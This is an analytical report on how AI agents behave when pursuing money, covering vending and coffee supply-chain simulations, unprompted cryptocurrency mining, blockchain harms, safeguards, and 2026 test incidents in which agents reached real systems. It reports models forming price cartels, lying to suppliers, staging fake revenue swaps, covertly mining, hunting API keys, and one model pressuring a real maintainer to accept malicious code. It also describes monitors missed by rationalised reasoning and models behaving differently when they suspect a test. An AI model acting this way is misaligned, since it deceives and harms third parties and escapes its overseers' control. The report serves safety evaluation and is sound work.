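Andon Labs' tests suggest that behaviour varies a lot between models. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in Vending-Bench Arena. Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds but lost to GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That account relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though Andon Labs ran the test. If it is accurate, an agent could win without being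 dishonest.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive tactics but that Claude Fable 5 returned to them, lying to a supplier about a competing quote and planning to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time even if the two models were equally prone to collusion.

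Claude Opus 5 continued the pattern. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes, and that it recognised price-fixing as a possible violation of US antitrust law but later moved towards similar schemes. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The number of broken truces is a poor measure of harm, though, because an agent that breaks a price-fixing deal deceives its rival but helps its customers.

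At least some of these tests also put the agents under pressure. According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work on Claude Mythos Preview, the Arena prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. We can't assume an agent would behave the same way if its owner simply asked it to make money.

Agents may also suspect that they are in a simulation. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* notes that a model can rationalise misconduct if it doesn't think it affects real people, in which case the tests would overstate how badly it behaves in real use. But the same suspicion led Opus 4.8 to wonder what punishments the simulation might contain, and it declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had instead cited ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well only because it fears the consequences might behave worse where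 it expects none.

### Pressure and a willing partner

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of pressure more directly. It simulated a coffee supply chain of two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, with an agent running each firm. The researchers asked the agents to maximise profit over 90 days and saw no misconduct. None of the eight models tested as a roaster traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message. However, the accounting rules removed most of the profit from the most obvious scheme, selling goods back and forth at inflated prices, so the agents had little incentive to try it.

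The researchers then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue over 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. They threatened to replace an agent that missed it and added, "How you achieve the revenue target is fully your decision." GPT-6 Astra proposed that each roaster sell the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each roaster could then record $30,000 in revenue without gaining anything.

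In another version, the target was $8,000 in profit. The researchers ran this both with and without a rule that cut the recorded value of overpriced stock at the end. The table shows how many of three runs included an inflated trade when GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster:

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, no correction for overpriced stock | Profit target, with the correction |
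|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same targets but always refused. It told GPT-6 Astra that the swap "would book revenue that has no real economic substance". Each pairing had only three runs, but the pattern is clear enough. Inflated trades were common when they helped to meet the target and the other firm agreed, and rare otherwise. They stopped when the researchers added one sentence to the prompt that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud. The agents then tried to meet the target by lawful means, such as selling below cost.

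In CoffeeBench, one honest agent was enough to block the scheme, but theft from a smart contract needs no accomplice.

### Agents that never placed a bet

An agent given a financial goal may not pursue money aggressively, or at all. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) had agents build models to predict market returns and bet a virtual $10 on them over four rounds. Eight of 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents and two of 16 Kimi K3 agents never bet, while all 16 Claude Opus 5.5 agents given the same prompts did. In a later experiment, none of eight Claude Haiku 4.5 agents bet.

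The agents that didn't bet probably failed to finish the job rather than showing restraint. Six of the eight GPT-5.6 Sol agents were in the same experiment, where they ended their turn while still building their models and nothing prompted them to start again. The instructions also let agents choose the size of their bets but required a bet in every round, so an agent that stayed out wasn't following the instructions.

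The same kind of goal led some agents to do nothing and others to bet recklessly. Agents that took part and could choose their stakes bet an average of 85% of their balance in the first round and 99% in later rounds. Eight agents reversed their predictions because of a misleading practice score, and 24 of the 25 bets they placed on reversed predictions lost money.

People also entered their own agents in public contests on the platform. In 296 conversations from these contests, Bencsik and colleagues recorded eight incidents involving the agents' conduct. Some agents searched the machine for API keys, which work like passwords for online services, and guessed a missing character in one. Others refused to copy rival participants' models. Looking for keys without permission to use them is closer to theft than anything in the vending simulations, but the participants wrote their own prompts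 and may have encouraged this.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best-known case of an agent seeking money without being asked happened outside a simulated business. Marino and Juels report that an agent surprised the Alibaba researchers developing it by opening covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency. Mining means doing computing work that helps run a blockchain in return for new currency.

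This case matters because the agent apparently chose both to mine and to do it covertly. One incident can't show that AI agents will tend to seek money and other resources because these help with almost any goal, though it fits that common AI safety argument. Mining could have been a step towards the agent's task, a behaviour that training had accidentally rewarded, or an imitation of something in its training data. To estimate how common such behaviour is, we would also need to know how many similar agents had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

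Mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers misuses their equipment and electricity, but it doesn't involve breaking into a contract or taking anyone's savings. The case is therefore evidence that an agent can start an unauthorised money-making activity by itself, but only weak evidence that one would steal from a smart contract.

### Do blockchains create new kinds of harm?

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents access to cryptocurrency makes them dangerous in new ways. In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme.

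The first claim, that agents already have access to cryptocurrency or will get it, is clearly true. Developers can use ready-made software to give an agent a wallet, and an agent called Terminal of Truths promoted a token it held until its holding was worth more than $1 million.

The second premise is that blockchains make harm harder to stop. They have no intermediaries, their ledgers are permanent and their addresses don't carry names. Marino and Juels also point out that contracts let strangers do business without trusting each other. They acknowledge gaps in these properties, such as the fact that some token issuers can freeze funds. These gaps weaken the premise, but there is still a real difference between blockchains and ordinary banking.

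The third premise is that agents make mistakes, work for criminals or have bad aims of their own. There is evidence for all three, though much less for the last.

From these premises Marino and Juels derive three kinds of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. The names are slightly misleading. "Autonomy", for instance, refers mainly to how hard it is to stop or undo what an agent does on a blockchain, whoever made the decision. The table shows how each kind of harm could arise with and without bad aims on the agent's part:

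| Kind of harm | A person directs the agent | The agent errs | The agent chooses a harmful means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: nobody can easily stop or reverse the action | Victims can't recover stolen money. | A mistaken payment is permanent. | The owner can switch off the agent, but its contracts keep running. |
| Anonymity: nobody can easily tell who is responsible | The criminal stays hidden. | The owner can't find out who received the money. | Investigators can't trace the harm to the agent. |
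| Automaticity: contracts pay strangers without any need for trust | The criminal can recruit accomplices. | A faulty contract keeps paying the wrong people. | The agent can recruit accomplices. |

None of the three depends on the agent having aims of its own. They make harm worse or harder to undo once something has gone wrong, but they aren't evidence of how often agents will go wrong. Automaticity also has a practical limit, because a contract that pays for a crime needs a trustworthy report that the crime took place.

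Anonymity may affect how agents behave as well as the consequences of their behaviour. In Sajja and Zimmermann's test, agents broke far fewer contracts when they expected to deal with the same partner again, and Opus 4.8 turned down collusion partly because it risked punishment. An agent with an anonymous address and a one-off opportunity has neither of these reasons to hold back. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but it would be easy to give agents the same opportunity with and without a traceable identity.

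The fourth premise, that these harms are "categorically new", is the weakest. People already use cryptocurrency to steal, hide and hire accomplices, and Marino and Juels acknowledge that critics may see only old crimes carried out by a new kind of actor. They reply that agents can work at a much larger scale, make errors, and pursue intermediate goals that their owners never intended. Scale makes an old crime cheaper to commit, which can matter enormously without creating a new category of harm. The claim of novelty is more convincing when an agent acts against its owner's wishes, because there may then be no guilty person to find, but this case also has the least evidence.

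### Who chose the harm?

The evidence is strongest for harm that a person directs. Agents have taken large sums on forks when told to, and criminals have used AI to break into companies. A person can also direct an agent that belongs to somebody else. Marino and Juels give the example of AIxbt, an agent with its own cryptocurrency, which sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had secretly given it a malicious command. An agent can cause this kind of harm without having bad aims if it has access to money and follows the wrong person's instructions.

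Agents have also lost real money by mistake. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. A bank might have stopped or reversed the payment, so the case illustrates what Marino and Juels mean by autonomy. Such errors, which theft benchmarks don't measure, may well become a common source of losses as more people give agents wallets, because they can happen without a criminal or a vulnerable contract.

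The mining incident and a good deal of evidence from simulations show agents choosing harmful means themselves. In the simulations, agents broke contracts, fixed prices and inflated revenue without being told to. But most of these acts were much milder than theft, the victims were simulated, and behaviour changed sharply with the model and the wording of the prompt. No agent in the cases described here stole from a smart contract after its owner had only asked it to make money.

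An owner's instructions and an agent's own choices are also hard to separate. An owner who tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit hasn't ruled out a pyramid scheme, even without asking for one. The prompts in CoffeeBench were similar, and one sentence about fraud or audits was enough to stop the inflated trades. If agents with wallets respond the same way, some of the harm that looks like an agent's own choice will come from owners who set a goal without limits.

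## Which safeguards have been tested and which have held

An AI company can refuse to help with a theft, a developer can fix a contract before anyone exploits it, and an exchange can refuse to cash out the stolen funds. Researchers have measured each of these safeguards much less carefully than they have measured agents' ability to steal. The most detailed evidence on safeguards is about isolating agents from real systems during tests, which seems to have worked in the smart contract benchmarks but failed in several other hacking tests in 2026.

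### Refusals, monitoring and verified access

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, and many add classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous activity. They can also watch for misuse and reserve their most capable models for vetted users. OpenAI lists safety training, automated monitoring, "trusted access for advanced capabilities" and enforcement among its protections against hacking. Anthropic has two access schemes. Project Glasswing is an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. Cheng and colleagues explain that the Cyber Verification Program is supposed to let Anthropic block suspicious activity more aggressively without cutting off defenders.

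Neither company seems to have published how often these controls stop someone who asks for help robbing a smart contract. The benchmarks don't measure this either, because A1's designers assumed a model without content restrictions, and Huang and colleagues ran their main tests through trusted-access programmes, with safety filters off where possible. Their scores are estimates of what a thief could do if these controls failed completely.

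The simplest test would be to run the same cases with the filters on and off. A single blocking rate would still not be enough, because a thief can try more than once. If a filter has a 90% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of eight attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. That chance falls to 10% if the company closes the account after the first blocked attempt and the thief can't open another. Account monitoring and identity checks could therefore matter as much as the filter.

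The test would also have to count the honest users the filter blocks. Auditors often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and thieves need the same thing. Suppose one request in 100 is malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of malicious requests and 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would block 90 from thieves and 495 from honest users. With verified access, approved auditors can bypass the filter, and the company can make it stricter for everyone else.

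This design is sensible, but it makes much of the risk depend on the vetting. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Claude Mythos 5 is available only through Glasswing and lacks the safety classifiers built into Claude Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Those classifiers therefore would not block someone who misused a member's access.

Monitoring can fail when the agent itself misbehaves. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded one of its monitors would probably have missed misconduct by Mythos 5 in an incident at the company. The model's reasoning contained invalid arguments that its actions were acceptable, and the monitor would probably have accepted them.

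### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls covers a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced past thefts almost as well as the best closed models. Some open-weight models also barely resist misuse. Basis Desk's *a16z Crypto Traps AI Hacking Agents With Malicious Code* (2026), an AI-written news report, describes hackers commonly using a family of DeepSeek models that lacks working refusals for some hacking requests.

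Restricting access to a closed model mostly delays attackers. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to 12 months. AISI had estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Developers can use a delay of half a year to check and upgrade their contracts, but it does little to protect contracts that nobody maintains unless users withdraw their money.

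### How the benchmarks isolate their agents

An exploit that runs on a fork moves no real money. But if the live contract still has the same flaw, the same transactions might work there too, so the test is safe only if the agent can't send them to the live blockchain.

CyberChainBench runs each agent in an isolated container, and its list of permitted connections excludes live exchanges and the services that handle pending transactions. EVMbench uses a local blockchain, and OpenAI says its software restricts unsafe commands.

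Tests on past thefts are also less risky than searches for zero-days. According to Huang and colleagues, every contract in their benchmark had already been patched, abandoned or drained. An exploit found in a zero-day search could work immediately on a live contract, and the search of 2,849 contracts produced two such exploits.

No agent is known to have reached a live blockchain from any of these benchmarks, but their creators mostly describe the isolation and give no results from attempts to break it. Tests on ordinary software provide a little evidence. AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat on some of its hacking tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. One attempt did no damage but could have succeeded if AISI had built its systems less securely.

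### The July 2026 incident

AISI used much less protection in a test it ran later in July 2026, in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also had the developers' classifiers switched off.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations:

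| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases people only narrowly avoided it, through their own vigilance.

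AISI had given the agents the access they used, so they did not break out of their test environment. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour started, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and contained the incident within about an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but this rate is a poor guide to how often it would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a configuration error also made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope. Mythos 5 also went out of scope in runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation.

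AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. That is reassuring about ordinary users, who get Fable 5 with its classifiers, but less so about Glasswing members, who according to iTnews receive Mythos 5 without them. Nobody has published a rerun with the classifiers on, so it is unknown whether they would have stopped the attack.

### Other tests that reached the internet

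Anthropic found four other incidents in hacking tests that one outside partner had built. The developers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan of its records had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

Agents at OpenAI escaped their containment, and Meta accidentally connected a test to the internet. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating all these incidents as the same failure, but he says nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them: "You just don’t test without monitoring."

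Monitoring would have helped, but it can't undo an agent's actions. A blockchain theft can be complete within a single transaction, so an alert a minute later would be too late. For smart contract tests, blocking the connection in advance matters more than monitoring.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October. AISI (2026) now says test environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

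AISI has run some later tests without real systems. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a test in which another AI model generated the response to everything the agent did. GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, but none of the targets existed. An agent may notice, though, that its environment is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it suspected this too often for them to trust the results.

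Smart contract researchers face less of a trade-off between safety and realism, because an agent attacking a contract on a fork (a copy of the blockchain) needs almost nothing from the outside world.

### Would a clear prohibition have been enough?

AISI did not tell the agents to avoid real people, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. The instruction might have helped, since one sentence about fraud or audits stopped the agents' inflated trades in the simulated coffee businesses described earlier.

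Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by recreating the July attack in a simulation. They took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue. In separate runs, they asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

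With about four additions, Mythos 5 said in most runs that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The prohibition therefore had a very large effect but was not reliable. A result of three in 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%, and all the runs began from the same point in one attack. The instruction was also in the model's summary of its own work, and an instruction from the user might have carried more weight.

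Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested, in which case the improvement might not carry over to real work.

The owner of an agent with a wallet can easily instruct it to stay within the law, and the instruction is clearly worth including. But the July replays are a good reason not to rely on it alone, and an agent that correctly answers questions about harm may still cause it.

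### Audits, pauses and upgrades

A developer can protect a contract even if a thief has an unrestricted agent. The best opportunity is an audit before launch, provided it covers the right code, which SafeMoon's audit did not. After launch, protection depends heavily on the safeguards the developer built into the contract.

Of the 541 exploited contracts in CyberChainBench, 153 (28%) were upgradeable. In the other 72%, nobody could have replaced the faulty code, even with a perfect repair. The best agent repaired 23.4% of the upgradeable cases that Huang and colleagues could test. If it did equally well on all the upgradeable contracts, it could have repaired about 7% of the full set. Developers may be able to repair a larger share of contracts in general, because the benchmark leaves out those whose developers fixed the flaw before a thief found it.

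Some contracts have a pause function, which lets the owner temporarily stop withdrawals or other activity. It works well if a defender finds the flaw first, but it is much less useful during an attack. Nearly all the thefts in CyberChainBench fit into a single transaction, so the owner could not have intervened partway through. A pause could still stop a thief from stealing again. The function also gives attackers a new target, since anyone who obtains the owner's key could freeze the contract. None of the main benchmarks measures how much money pause functions save.

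Bug bounties and white-hat rescues depend even more on who finds the flaw. One of the two zero-days in the 2025 search ended in a rescue and the other in a theft. Defenders can also set decoys. Basis Desk reports that in November 2026 the investment firm a16z crypto showed in a laboratory that decoys can mislead attacking agents.

### Do repairs keep pace with discoveries?

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it, and there is little evidence on how quickly smart contract flaws are fixed. Measuring this would require knowing what share of flaws developers had fixed 30 or 90 days after receiving the report.

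Developers fixed most of the flaws they accepted from EvoPoC, but these developers had invited reports. In the 2025 search, neither owner replied. This suggests that a responsive owner matters more than a better search tool.

AI companies have mostly subsidised the search for flaws. OpenAI promised $10 million in credits for defensive work, and free scanning for widely used open-source projects. This helps maintainers who have time to act on the results. For others, it could lengthen the list of flaws waiting to be fixed, and a thief whose agent finds one of them independently can still exploit it.

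### Identity checks and frozen tokens

After a theft, the remaining safeguards can only reduce how much the thief keeps. Many exchanges must identify their customers before converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, can often freeze tokens held at a particular address.

Recovering funds from exchanges and freezing tokens have both had some effect. The FBI recovered part of the SafeMoon money from accounts at an exchange, and the Binance thief lost about $40 million rushing to swap tokens that issuers could freeze. But that loss was less than 1% of the $6.4 billion total.

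Marino and Juels doubt that these controls are enough, because stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. As more businesses accept stablecoins directly, criminals may also have less need for an exchange. SCONE-bench measures an agent's gains in a blockchain's native token, such as ether, which can't be frozen this way because it has no issuer.

### Limits on agents' wallets

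Marino and Juels propose several controls designed for agents, but they present them as subjects for research and have not tested them.

| Proposal | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Large losses when an agent makes a mistake or follows a criminal's instructions | They don't limit what the agent can take from others. |
| Wallets that need several signatures | Any payment that a person or a more trusted agent rejects | The person has to understand the transaction. |
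| Reversible transactions | Permanent losses from errors and thefts | Somebody has to decide which transactions to reverse. |
| Kill switches in contracts that agents create | Harm that continues after the owner stops the agent | A malicious agent or owner can leave the switch out. |
| Monitoring of agents' accounts | Harm that follows a recognisable pattern | It is hard to tell an agent's account from a person's. |
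| Human approval of unusual payments | Errors and suspicious transfers | The agent might deceive the person into approving. |

Marino and Juels raise the last two weaknesses themselves.

Spending limits have the clearest use. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have prevented nearly all the loss from Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip. The same limit would do little to stop an agent from robbing a contract, because the agent would be receiving money and could often borrow what it needed within the same transaction. Requiring a person to approve every transaction would cover both cases, but would remove much of the reason for having an autonomous agent.

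Marino and Juels want the restrictions to apply only to agents, because other blockchain users would resist being restricted. But they argue that agents are hard to distinguish from people because blockchain addresses carry no names. The restrictions would therefore mostly bind agents whose owners declare them. They would also miss an agent that learned to use cryptocurrency without its developer's help, which is why Marino and Juels want developers to test all agents for this ability before release.

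The July incident is evidence against relying on training to make agents safe, since Mythos 5 had been through such training. The opposing view is that the risks are overblown and that better training may make agents safe. If so, elaborate wallet controls would be a poor use of effort, but simple spending limits take so little effort that they are worthwhile either way.

### Should researchers publish these benchmarks?

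OpenAI, Anthropic, and Huang and colleagues released their benchmark tasks and the software for running them, while A1's creators withheld their code.

Huang and colleagues argue that their benchmark gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get. All the thefts come from a public archive, and the benchmark introduces no new attack techniques. Two of the three tasks, detection and repair, are directly useful to defenders. They also defend the exploitation task, arguing that developers need to know which flaws are exploitable to decide what to fix first.

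Publishing a benchmark also lets other people check it and the results reported on it. OpenZeppelin found that four of the flaws listed in EVMbench were not real, and Peng and colleagues could not reproduce the best exploitation score OpenAI had reported. Cheng and colleagues add that the field needs more public tests, because misjudging what models can do has worse consequences as they improve.

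The best argument against publication concerns the software more than the list of past thefts, because a program that copies a blockchain, runs an exploit and calculates the profit could also help a thief test attacks on other contracts. Xiao and colleagues similarly moved from past thefts to contracts with no known flaws. A company or criminal group could also use the profit score as a reward when training a model to steal. Although the original targets are no longer worth robbing, other developers may have copied the same faulty code.

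Releasing the software probably gives thieves little extra help at present. Tools for making forks are already public, and a skilled thief could build a basic scaffold from published descriptions. But nobody seems to have measured this effect, for example by comparing what people of similar skill can do with and without the software.

Researchers could instead publish the cases and scores but give the software that runs exploits only to vetted groups. OpenZeppelin could still have found its four errors, since it needed only the code and the descriptions of the flaws, but Peng and colleagues would have needed permission for their rerun. This would slow independent checking, especially by researchers without connections to a large company, and keep the software from small projects that want to test their own contracts.

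One advantage of delaying a software release is that the group keeps the choice to release later, since it can't reliably withdraw software once it is public. Basis Desk describes an open-source hacking agent that its developer removed from public view in October 2026, after attackers had begun using it. Copies remained in circulation, and in early November the security firm Censys found more than 1,600 of the agent's control panels exposed on the internet.
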